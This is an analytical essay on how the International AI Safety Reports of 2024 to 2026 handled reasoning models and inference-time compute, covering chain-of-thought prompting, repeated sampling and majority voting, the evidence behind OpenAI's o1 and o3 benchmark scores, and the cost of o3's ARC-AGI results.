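# Reasoning models and inference-time compute in the International AI Safety Reports, 2024 to 2026

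## The reports and the two ways of spending computing power

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, which is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The series covers what these systems can do, what harm might result from them and what methods exist for limiting that harm. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and about 30 governments back it.

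The series began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support a shared account of the science. Six months later, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented an interim version, the work of 75 experts, before a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, with 96 experts, before a summit in Paris. The team issued two short Key Updates on 15 October and 25 November 2025, then published the second edition in February 2026 with guidance from over 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

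Over those 21 months, developers changed how they improve their models. In May 2024, the standard explanation of progress was that companies trained bigger models on more data. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that gains came increasingly from refinements after initial training and from extra computing power when models are used.

Governments back the reports, but the writers have full discretion over the content. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, and the British government runs the secretariat together with Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. Panel members who still disagree can put their objection on record, as Ireland's Ciarán Seoighe did in 2024 when he found the tone of the interim report too negative.

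AI companies build the systems and publish much of the research on them, so involving them in the reports risks conflicts of interest. Bengio excluded company representatives from the interim version for this reason, but companies reviewed drafts from 2025 onwards. The industry reviewers listed in January 2025 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta but not OpenAI, which had just released o1, the first prominent reasoning model. OpenAI is on the 2026 list. In every edition, an asterisk marks references from AI companies, and it appears often in the material on reasoning models.

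The writers summarise the evidence, say where experts agree and leave the choice of response to governments. Bengio wrote in the first full edition that the aim is to be "highly relevant for AI policy, but not in any way prescriptive". This approach makes the conclusions less definite. Where experts disagree, the reports tend to give the full range of opinion. On the most important question, how fast AI will advance, the first edition's range runs from slow to extremely rapid, which rules out very little.

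### The cut-off dates

The first full edition draws on work published before 5 December 2024, and the second on work published before December 2025. The interim report states no cut-off date. Some cut-off is unavoidable because outside specialists, senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and the nominees of 30 governments have to review a draft. Both full editions were published within about two months of their cut-offs.

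A two-month gap before publication matters more in this field than in most sciences. During that gap for the first edition, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3, and Bengio judged them important enough to add his own note at the front of the report. The delay after publication is longer. In January 2026, the first edition was still the latest full edition, but the evidence summarized in its main text was more than a year old, and the Key Updates could only partly make up for that.

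Bengio calls the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities can advance faster than anyone can gather evidence about their effects, so governments must either act on thin evidence or risk acting too late. His example is cheating with AI at schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The cut-offs also matter when judging the reports, because a claim that seems in hindsight to overlook something may have been a fair summary of everything public at the cut-off.

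### Training and inference

Current AI models are very large networks of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. In Bengio's example, a model is shown the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and has to predict the 501st. Its guesses are random at first, but after each mistake an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next guess. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, which are words, characters or pieces of words. This first and usually largest stage is called pre-training. Everything after it, such as further training on chosen examples or rewards for good answers, is called post-training.

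All of this takes computing power, or "compute", which researchers count in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Bengio's interim report gives a figure of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations for a typical notable model of 2010 and about 10<sup>25</sup> for Inflection-2, the largest model of 2023 with a published figure. This ten-billion-fold rise in thirteen years happened mostly because companies were willing to buy and run more chips.

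Inference is what happens afterwards, when someone uses the model. The weights now stay fixed. A language model reads the question, computes one token of output, adds that token to what it has read, and computes the next. Each token costs another pass through the network, so a long answer costs more than a short one. As a rough sum:

inference compute ≈ questions asked × answers per question × tokens per answer × compute per token

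The last factor depends mainly on the size of the model, though it rises slowly as the text gets longer. The first factor grows when a product gains users. A developer can also deliberately raise the two middle factors to try to get a better answer. This is inference scaling, which means letting a trained model use more compute on each problem.

A school arithmetic problem can illustrate why more tokens can make an answer better. A school buys 14 boxes of 24 pencils and gives 9 pencils to each of its 31 pupils. How many pencils are left?

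A model that answers directly must do two multiplications and a subtraction within the few passes it takes to write "57", without writing down any intermediate results. It may well produce a plausible but wrong number, such as 47 or 67. A model that works in steps first writes that 14 × 24 = 336, then that 31 × 9 = 279, and finally that 336 − 279 = 57. This takes perhaps thirty or forty tokens instead of one or two. Each intermediate result becomes part of the text the model reads when it computes what follows, so no single pass has to do more than a small piece of the work.

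Those written steps are a chain of thought. Users could get ordinary models to write one by asking, a method that *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) had described. Developers train a reasoning model, mostly by rewarding right answers, to write long chains without being asked, including false starts and checks of its own work. The two ways of spending computing power are therefore not entirely separate, because it takes compute to train the model to write these chains and more compute each time it writes one.

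Reasoning steps have to come before the answer to affect it. Bengio and colleagues give two responses, adapted from real ones, to a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The system without reasoning starts with "sugar cube" and then defends this line by line, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. The reasoning system goes through the clues first, considers a pencil and a candle, and settles on a coffee bean. Both systems wrote plenty of text, but the first had already given its answer, so its text could only justify it.

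Longer chains do not always help. If the model writes 326 instead of 336 in the first line of the pencil problem, it will confidently give the wrong answer, 47, unless it goes back and checks. Bengio and colleagues also note that reasoning systems sometimes produce irrelevant or repetitive chains, which use as much computing power per token as useful ones.

### Many answers instead of one long one

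The other middle factor in the calculation is the number of answers per question. Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different chains on different attempts. Suppose five attempts at the pencil problem give 57, 57, 47, 57 and 67. A simple program can then pick the most common answer, 57.

Five chains of forty tokens use about as much computing power as one chain of two hundred. In the single long chain, each step can build on the last, and the model can detect and correct errors. Separate attempts cannot build on each other, but they can run at the same time, so the user waits no longer than for one, and an error in one does not affect the others.

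How well sampling works depends on how the final answer is chosen. Suppose each of five independent attempts is right 60% of the time, and all wrong attempts give the same wrong number, which is the worst case for a vote. A majority vote is then right about 68% of the time, a modest gain for five times the computing power. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers the success rate to about 32%. With a reliable check instead of a vote, such as a test that a piece of software must pass, one right attempt among the five is enough, and the success rates become about 99% and 92%. These figures overstate how well sampling works, because real attempts by one model are not independent. A model that misreads a question tends to misread it every time. Checking still works better than voting, which favours fields such as mathematics and programming, where answers are often easy to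 check.

The reports' terms do not always distinguish the two methods. In January 2025 Bengio used "inference-time enhancements" for any technique that improves a system after its initial training without changing the underlying model. The term covers clever prompts, majority votes, long chains of thought and scaffolding, which is software around a model that gives it tools or guides it from step to step. By 2026 Bengio and colleagues preferred "inference-time scaling" and described it as extra compute for intermediate steps before the final answer. That description fits long chains of thought much better than majority votes.

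### The interim report's account of compute

Bengio's May 2024 report attributed progress to what went into training. The compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year and their training data two and a half times, while better algorithms let developers get the same performance from 1.5 to 3 times less compute each year. The emphasis on size was based on "scaling laws", which researchers had found by experiment. When developers increase a model's size, data and training compute together, its errors in predicting the next token fall by a predictable amount. These laws describe average performance and could not be used to predict when a particular skill would appear. They are also not guaranteed to hold beyond the range of the experiments.

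Many researchers agreed that scale had driven most of the recent gains, but they disagreed about whether it would produce sound reasoning. One camp expected more compute, perhaps with moderate new ideas, to lead to systems at a broadly human level. The other held that such models lacked causal reasoning, common sense and a flexible picture of the world, and that only conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and hard to predict, would supply them. Bengio mentioned, in part of one sentence, that many researchers were looking for ways to get slow, controlled, rule-based reasoning out of existing models.

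The interim report discusses inference compute mainly as the cost of serving customers. Bengio wrote that it had grown because the number of users had grown. He gave two figures: a reported estimate that OpenAI's systems cost $700,000 a day to run in April 2023, and a 60% share for inference in the emissions of Google's AI infrastructure as of 2022. The first comes to about $255 million a year, and the chapter on global inequality cites it again as far more than most universities can afford. Both figures support the point that running AI had become expensive. Neither can show whether using more compute per question improves the answers, because neither separates the number of questions from the compute used on each.

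Yet much of the evidence for inference scaling was already in the interim report, scattered over several sections. The report lists prompting a model to "think step-by-step" among the ways people discover abilities after a model's release, which is a reason early tests may underestimate the model. It also notes that large models could add big numbers accurately when prompted to calculate in steps, and that they did better at formal reasoning with tools and several attempts. On MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, GPT-4 first scored 42.5%, and other researchers later reached 84.3% using GPT-4, close to the score of expert human testers. A larger pre-training run does not explain this improvement. Prompts, tools and repeated attempts can all contribute to such a gain, but the report does not specify which of them did.

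*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues, 2023) provides the most suggestive numbers. Bengio drew on it to report that many techniques applied after pre-training, including structured reasoning and choosing the best of several responses, raised a model's score on a given benchmark as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would have, and in some cases more than twentyfold. These figures come close to measuring how much training compute would match the benefit of extra inference compute, but they apply only to individual benchmarks and include methods, such as fine-tuning, that need no extra compute at the time of use.

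The interim report classed these techniques as algorithmic progress. It stressed that they were cheap, so people with few resources could use them to advance capabilities, and that governance should take them into account. It did not treat the compute they use as something developers might scale up year after year, as they had done with training compute. It projected that by the end of 2026 some models would have 40 to 100 times the training compute of the largest published models of 2023, with methods 3 to 20 times more efficient. The projection did not include the compute a model uses on each question. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, four months after the interim report came out.

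## OpenAI's o1 in the main text of the January 2025 edition

The first full edition covers o1 in its main text, although the model became available less than three months before the edition's cut-off of 5 December 2024. Inference scaling was already part of the report before Bengio added his late note on o3, and the executive summary discusses it. In the chapter on capabilities, o1 appears in the sections on how developers build general-purpose AI (1.1), what it can do now (1.2) and what it may do in the coming years (1.3).

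In May 2024, Bengio attributed the cost of running AI to growth in the number of users. In section 1.3 of the January edition, he added that companies were also increasing this cost by letting systems run for longer on a question, or by combining the results of several models, to get better answers. But he repeated the two cost figures from May, which predate o1 and so cannot reflect the effect of reasoning models.

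### What o1 scored

The January 2025 edition compares o1 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without training in long chains of thought, on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. o1 scored 83% and GPT-4o scored 13%. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), o1 did well enough to qualify for the national olympiad. It also scored 94.8% on MATH, level with an olympiad gold medallist and about ten points above the best GPT-4 result in the interim report.

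The 70-point gap on the qualifying exam cannot be attributed to longer chains of thought alone. The International AI Safety Report does not give the number of attempts behind either score, and a score based on the most common of many answers is not comparable with one from a single attempt. The two models were also trained differently.

The scores for science questions come from Epoch AI, an outside research organisation. GPQA Diamond is a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which people without a doctorate in the field cannot answer correctly even with internet access. GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, slightly better than guessing, and GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024. In September, o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 70%, about as well as experts with a relevant doctorate. Accuracy rose by 16 points in the first eleven months and by 21 points in the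 next four. Bengio attributes the increase partly to o1-preview's long chain of thought, which cannot explain all of it because more than two fifths of the gain came before o1.

o1's advantage was less clear in programming. It performed at the 89th percentile of human competitors on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and resolved 41% of a sample of real engineering tasks from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. In the same section, Bengio reports that the best score on a high-quality subset of SWE-bench, a test also built from GitHub tasks, rose from 22% to 45% between April and August 2024, before OpenAI released o1. The samples may differ, so the four-point gap between the two systems means little, but the GitHub results show no sign of a leap like the one in mathematics.

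There is even less sign of an advantage for o1 in longer practical work. The January 2025 edition cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, for an evaluation on 77 tasks, from exploiting simple website flaws to training machine learning models. It gives a single figure for GPT-4o, o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which, with scaffolding, succeeded at nearly 40% of the tasks, about the same as humans given 30 minutes for each. On seven difficult AI research tasks, o1 made some progress on two and fully completed none. If its advantage in mathematics had carried over to this kind of work, one would expect to see it in these results.

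### Capability and the logarithm of compute

Bengio combines o1's success with two studies to reach the edition's most general claim about inference compute, which is that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of the computing power spent on a problem. As a formula:

score ≈ a + b × log<sub>10</sub>(inference compute)

Here a is the score at one unit of compute, and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. Suppose b is 10. A model that scores 50% then needs ten times the compute to reach 60%, a hundred times to reach 70% and a thousand times to reach 80%. If the 50% version costs one cent a question, the 80% version costs ten dollars. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, since no score can pass 100%.

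Training compute has a similar drawback, as Bengio points out, and companies have kept buying more of it anyway. But a developer pays for training once and for inference on every question.

If a model cost $100 million to train and one cent per question to run, using ten times the inference compute on a million hard questions would add $90,000, while using ten times the training compute would add $900 million. For a company answering ten billion questions, either choice would add $900 million. Extra inference compute can therefore be worth the cost for a small number of valuable problems but not for a mass-market product.

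The older of the two studies, Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), examined several techniques that let a developer replace training compute with inference compute, or the reverse. Pruning, for example, removes parts of a trained network so that it takes less compute to run, while telling a model to reason in a chain of thought uses more compute per answer but improves the answers. Techniques and fields varied too much for precise figures, but as a rule of thumb Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to save about a factor of ten in compute, according to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*.

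Increasing inference compute, the kind of scaling that o1 made prominent, can substitute for some additional training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay that draws on Villalobos and Atkinson and on a 2021 paper by Jones, estimates that using ten times the inference compute on a task often improves performance as much as using 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, this trade-off works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns outside it.

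The title of the other study, by Snell, Lee, Xu and Kumar (2024), is also its conclusion: *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. "Test-time compute" is another name for inference compute, and the parameters are the model's weights. If the conclusion is right, a developer can sometimes do better by using more compute on each answer than by building a bigger model. The result depends on how the developer uses the extra compute, which is why the title includes "optimally".

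Bengio presents the two studies as research published since the interim report. Snell and colleagues' study was, but Villalobos and Atkinson published theirs in July 2023, ten months before the interim report. The trade-off had therefore already been described when the interim report treated inference compute mainly as the cost of serving customers. Both studies also predate o1, so neither could have tested it. They support the idea that more inference compute can increase capability, but they are weaker evidence for how o1 would improve with ever longer chains of thought.

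### Repeated sampling and the problem of choosing

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gives more detailed numbers. Bengio cites it elsewhere in the chapter for the technique of generating several answers and selecting among them. The researchers let models make up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was right.

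Repeated tries can raise coverage a lot even when each one is unlikely to succeed. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that it fails all 50 tries is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%, so it has about a 92% chance of producing at least one correct answer. This helps only if a person or program can recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones.

On a single problem, the gains from more tries soon run out. But coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, can rise roughly logarithmically with the number of tries when a test's problems differ greatly in difficulty. For example, if a model solves one problem in one try out of 10, another in one out of 100 and a third in one out of 1,000, its expected coverage is about 25% with ten tries at each, 58% with a hundred and 88% with a thousand. Each tenfold increase adds roughly 30 percentage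 points because it brings a harder problem within reach.

Brown and colleagues often found a near-logarithmic rise over several orders of magnitude. The equation they fitted to their results is

c ≈ exp(a × k<sup>b</sup>)

where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants for a given model and test. With both constants negative, coverage keeps rising towards 100% without passing it, which the simple logarithmic formula cannot manage. The fit is less exact than for the scaling laws of training, and some results, such as those of one Llama model on formal mathematics proofs, do not follow the curve closely.

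On SWE-bench Lite, a set of programming problems from GitHub, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80. With the same scaffolding and one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

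Many attempts by a weaker model are better than fewer by a stronger one only on some tasks. At a fixed amount of compute, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had higher coverage than one with 70 billion on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model almost always did better on contest programming. Repeated sampling also doesn't help when a model lacks the skill altogether. Models from the small Pythia family solved no contest programming problems even with 10,000 attempts. With repeated sampling, one of them, with only 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. This is weak evidence of mathematical ability, because coverage on MATH requires only a correct final answer, and with 10,000 attempts some of those answers may be lucky guesses.

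For programming and formal proofs, software tests and proof checkers can pick out correct answers automatically. For ordinary mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and reward models, which are trained to rate answers. When the number of attempts per MATH problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the better of these selection methods improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. On more than half of the problems, the model produced a correct answer that the selection method failed to choose.

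The arithmetic of voting explains some of this. If five independent answers are each 60% likely to be right, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. With 101 such answers, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each answer is only 40% likely to be right and the wrong ones all agree, a vote among 101 is right only about 2% of the time. More votes make the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong. Once that answer wins on nearly every problem, further attempts add almost nothing to accuracy.

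Good ways of checking answers therefore matter at least as much as compute, and they matter in training too. Bengio notes that training on machine-generated data has succeeded mostly in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can formally check the output. It was still unclear whether such training would work in fields like medical research, where checking one answer can require an experiment lasting months or years.

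### Whether the model had changed

The edition is inconsistent about where o1's gains came from. Bengio counts o1's long chains of thought among inference-time enhancements, which by definition leave the underlying model unchanged. But in section 1.1 he attributes the recent improvement in multi-step reasoning largely to fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Later in the same section, he lists o1 under advances in "system integration", which means combining a finished model with other components, and credits "more advanced scaffolding and training methods".

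In section 1.3, Bengio says more specifically that o1 improved largely by learning from chains of thought it had generated itself, with an analysis of which ones led to success or failure. This is training, so o1 does not fit the definition of an inference-time enhancement, although asking GPT-4o to think step by step does. The scaffolding explanation is also hard to assess, because Bengio names no software around o1 that would have produced the gains.

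o1's gains probably needed both training and inference compute. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Forethought supports this, showing that o1's score on AIME depends on the compute used in both post-training and inference. A developer could improve the model by training it for longer, letting it write more, or both.

This affects who can obtain the gains. Anyone with access to a model can try better prompts or take a vote among several answers, including after the developer has finished its safety tests. Training a model to reason requires access to its weights, along with compute, expertise and suitable problems. Normally only the developer can train a closed model this way, but any sufficiently capable group can try it with an open-weight model, whose weights are available for download.

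A government that classes o1's gains as an inference-time enhancement might therefore expect users to get similar gains from existing closed models. If it understood the role of training, it would expect the largest gains to come from new models, which testers can at least examine before release. Users could still enhance those models afterwards, which Bengio identifies as a difficulty for policymakers because the developer's original tests do not cover later fine-tuning or inference-time enhancements by others.

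The January 2025 edition cites a review of 16 enhancement methods by Davidson and colleagues, as the interim report had. The methods generally took less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training and improved capabilities about as much as five times more pre-training would.

To compare such different methods, Davidson and colleagues estimate a "compute-equivalent gain". They take a model trained with compute C, apply an enhancement, and estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The gain is C′ divided by C. Many of the estimates are lower bounds because they come from published results rather than new experiments. If a small enhanced model beats a model trained with 20 times more compute, for example, they record a gain of more than 20.

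Here are five of their sixteen methods:

| Method | Equivalent increase in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | More than 20 times on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting for a chain of thought | More than 9 times on many tests | None | 10 |
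| Running a model as an agent that splits up tasks and learns from its mistakes | More than 10 times on a programming test | None | About 80 |
| Generating 100 answers and choosing the one a trained checker rates highest | More than 26 times on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on clean scientific data and taking a majority vote | More than 2,000 times on two mathematics tests, more than 6 times on two science tests | About 10% | More than 64 for mathematics, more than 16 for science |

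The figure of less than 1% covers only the one-time cost of fine-tuning, and even that cost is sometimes higher. Inference can cost 100 or more times the usual amount, as with the trained checker. Which cost matters depends on the user. An answer usually costs so little that someone who wants to demonstrate a dangerous capability once may not mind paying 200 times as much, but a company with millions of customers will care a great deal.

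Bengio's figure for the gain is also slightly off. As he had correctly written in the interim report, most of the methods gave gains of more than 5 times, so 5 is closer to a minimum than to a typical value. However, two of the sixteen methods had no estimate of the gain, and Davidson and colleagues express little confidence in any single number. They also warn that an enhancement often helps with one kind of task, while more pre-training tends to help with all kinds.

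The review appeared in December 2023, nine months before o1, and covers nothing quite like it. It therefore neither supports nor excludes the claim that a small company could reproduce o1 for less than 1% of the cost of pre-training GPT-4o. Bengio states that o1 needed significantly more compute in both training and use, but does not say how much, so these sources don't establish what o1 cost.

### Doubts about o1's reasoning

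Bengio took o1's scores seriously but thought the extent of its reasoning was still unclear. The most concrete evidence against o1's ability to reason comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh, Shahrokhi and colleagues, 2024). When the researchers inserted obviously irrelevant sentences into primary school mathematics problems, o1-preview's accuracy fell by 17.5%. A model that had been getting 95% of the problems right would then score about 78%, whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a proportion.

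The pencil problem from the previous section illustrates the error. A school has 336 pencils and gives away 279, which leaves 57. Now add the sentence "Five of the pencils are slightly shorter than the others". The answer is still 57, but a model that uses every number in the problem may subtract the five and answer 52. A hundred times more inference compute will not necessarily help, because the model can still carefully carry out the wrong calculation.

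Bengio also reports two studies, one of them *GSM-Symbolic*, in which models' error rates grew faster with the number of steps in a problem than a constant chance of error per step would predict. With a constant 5% chance of error at each step and no corrections, a model would complete 10 steps correctly 60% of the time and 20 steps 36% of the time. If real models do worse than this, they need to catch their own mistakes for longer reasoning to help.

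Some researchers conclude from such failures that these systems "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning". Bengio quotes this view and adds that expert opinion is mixed, which seems fair, because the irrelevant-sentence result is too weak to support that conclusion. School mathematics problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a model that uses one may have misjudged what the questioner wants, rather than being unable to reason about quantities. It would help to know how pupils do on the same altered problems. Bengio describes the models' error patterns as different from those of humans, but gives no human score to compare with the 17.5% fall.

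The edition also includes contrary evidence. Some models did well on mathematics problems whose solutions were not in their training data, which is hard to explain by memorisation alone. Bengio also sensibly points out that a model can both memorise and reason, so finding one does not rule out the other. The study still shows that irrelevant wording could cause o1-preview to make mistakes on problems meant for children. This does not settle what "genuine" reasoning is, but it is a good reason to check the model's answers before relying on them.

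### A possible "additional path"

The edition's forecasts are still mostly about training. Bengio wrote that if trends continued, developers would train some models with about 100 times the compute of the largest 2023 models by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times by 2030. He discussed whether there would be enough chips, electricity, data and money for this. He added that nobody had scientifically established that the main scaling laws were breaking down, despite news reports that larger training runs were starting to disappoint.

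The January 2025 edition describes inference scaling as something that "may provide an additional path if traditional training scaling yields diminishing returns". Bengio calls it potentially more effective than the older approach and expects it to help most where reasoning matters more, such as in science, software engineering and planning. The executive summary also raises the possibility that companies will pursue both approaches and use even more compute overall. This seems more likely than using inference scaling only as a fallback, since a developer who does a larger training run can also let the model write for longer.

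The January 2025 edition projects growth in training compute but not in inference compute, and it doesn't estimate how much more compute o1 used per question than GPT-4o. This is a serious gap if scores rise with the logarithm of compute. In the earlier illustration, each tenfold increase adds 10 points. If developers raised inference compute fourfold every year, as they had been doing with training compute, they would gain about 6 points a year. If they instead raised it a thousandfold at once, they would gain 30 points, which would look like a breakthrough, but another 30 would take a million times the original compute. o1's scores in late 2024 were compatible with either the start of a steady trend or a large one-time jump.

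## OpenAI's o3 and the Chair's late note

On 20 December 2024, fifteen days after the edition's cut-off, OpenAI presented test scores for o3, its successor to o1, in a half-hour broadcast titled "Early evals for OpenAI o3". Willison (2024) recorded the broadcast minute by minute in *Live blog*. OpenAI did not release o3 but invited outside researchers to apply to test its safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, planned to launch a smaller version, o3-mini, around the end of January and the full model shortly after.

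The UK government (2025) published the first full edition on 29 January. Bengio had added a short note, with a chart of test scores, before the key findings. He left the experts' findings unchanged except for footnotes that refer readers to the note. These footnotes appear in the key findings on how fast capabilities have grown, how fast they may grow and the evidence dilemma, and in the executive summary's account of inference scaling. Bengio mentions R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January, so he was still working on the note in the last nine days before publication.

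The Chair's main claim is that o3 did significantly better than any earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests in programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. He wrote that it beat many, but not all, human experts on some of these tests. He considered its result on one abstract reasoning test a breakthrough that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He took the results as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate", and suggested that inference scaling may help overcome earlier limitations.

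Bengio was more cautious about the consequences. He asked readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote their risk assessments. He said o3 might affect areas including cyber attacks, biological attacks, jobs, loss of control and energy use. But nobody yet had evidence of its real-world effects, and no available information could confirm or rule out major new risks.

### The scores and who measured them

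Bengio's chart shows leading models' scores from June 2023 to December 2024 on tests including ARC-AGI, FrontierMath, AIME 2024 and SWE-bench. The table below gives o3's scores on these four tests and on two others that OpenAI showed in the broadcast. The SWE-bench figures come from 80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?*, and the FrontierMath figures come from an OpenAI chart that The Decoder reproduced.

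| Test | Earlier score for comparison | o3 | Who tested o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, abstract puzzles | 32% (o1, highest setting) | 75.7% and 87.5% | ARC Prize |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 2.0% (best earlier model) | 25.2% | OpenAI |
| AIME 2024, school mathematics contest | 83.3% (o1) | 96.7% | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench, real programming tasks | 48.9% (o1) | 71.7% | OpenAI |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 78.0% (o1) | 87.7% | OpenAI |
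| Codeforces, contest programming | 1891 rating (o1) | 2727 rating | OpenAI |

The gains vary more than the percentages suggest. AIME consists of two papers of 15 problems a year, so o3's lead over o1 there comes to four problems, 29 right instead of 25. o1 had left little room for improvement. The Codeforces gap is much larger. Under the standard Elo formula for such ratings, a competitor who is d points ahead should win a share of

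1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

of the contests between the two. With d at 836, that is about 99%.

Only the ARC-AGI result came from an outside tester. OpenAI produced the rest, on a model that was not yet on sale. Epoch AI later compared developers' reported GPQA scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs and found that most agreed closely. Small differences are still unreliable. OpenAI's chart gives o1-preview 78.3% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI had measured 70%, a gap nearly as large as o3's reported lead over o1. The evidence for a real advance is that all six tests showed improvement, several of them by a wide margin.

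Bengio's chart also makes the improvement look a little faster than it was, because he plotted o3 at its announcement date and the other models at their release dates. The public got o3 on 16 April 2025, almost four months after the announcement, and by then it was a different model. Bengio warns in the caption that some recent models, including o3, benefited from better scaffolding and more computing power during the tests. The rising scores therefore reflect both better models and more compute per question, and the chart doesn't separate the two.

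### A test with small grids

The breakthrough that surprised Bengio was on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, runs this test. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the left grid into the right one, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Here is a very easy made-up task, in which each number stands for a colour and 0 for an empty cell:

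```
Example 1          Example 2          Question

3 0 0    3 0 0     0 0 7    0 0 7     0 0 0
0 0 0 →  0 3 0     0 0 0 →  0 7 0     0 0 0 →  ?
0 0 0    0 0 3     0 0 0    7 0 0     4 0 0
```

The rule is to draw a diagonal from the coloured corner to the opposite corner in the same colour, so the answer has 4s running from the bottom left to the top right. Neither example starts from a bottom corner or uses colour 4, so copying an example does not work. Real tasks have larger grids and less obvious rules, but according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), they rely only on basic ideas that children typically acquire before the age of four.

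Language models had done badly on these puzzles for years. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet puts GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. He explains the low scores by describing a language model as a store of small programs learned from human text. In his view, the model can retrieve and run a program that fits the question, but it cannot combine old programs into a new one for an unfamiliar task. Many researchers who held a similar view expected models to take longer to do well on the test.

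"Out of reach" was true only of general-purpose models, though. Chollet also reports that brute-force search had reached up to 50% years earlier, and that a large ensemble of low-compute, specialised programs from a public competition could now score 81% on a separate private set of tasks. Computers could therefore already solve much of ARC-AGI-1, but o3 was notable as a general-purpose language model that had caught up with the specialised programs.

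### The price of twelve points

At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3 at two levels of compute, on 100 tasks that it does not publish:

| | Cheaper setting | Dearer setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The first 75.7 points cost $2,680, or about $35 each, and the next 11.8 points cost another $453,320, or about $38,400 each. Each point corresponds to one of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. If the score rises with the logarithm of compute, as the edition's main text says, these two results imply about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, though two results are too few to show whether that relation holds here.

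o3 used about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both settings, so the additional compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Attempts can run in parallel, which is why 170 times the compute took only about 11 times as long. OpenAI did not disclose how the system arrived at a final answer from 1,024 attempts. Chollet guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought while another model rates them, but said this was speculation.

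The rise from 75.7% to 87.5% bears on Bengio's claim about inference scaling because it is good evidence that one trained model solves more puzzles when it can make many more attempts. It is not evidence about longer chains of thought, which the edition's main text treats as the most promising form of inference scaling. It also accounts for only about 12 points of the gain from o1 to o3. The larger rise, from o1's 32% to o3's 75.7%, is between two different models.

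Training may account for much of that larger rise. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, which would be 300 of the 400. This was legitimate, because ARC Prize publishes those tasks so that entrants can learn the format. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training helped. Chollet credited a new idea more than computing power: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." Bengio used Chollet's post as a source for the chart but mentioned neither the training nor Chollet's view of the cause.

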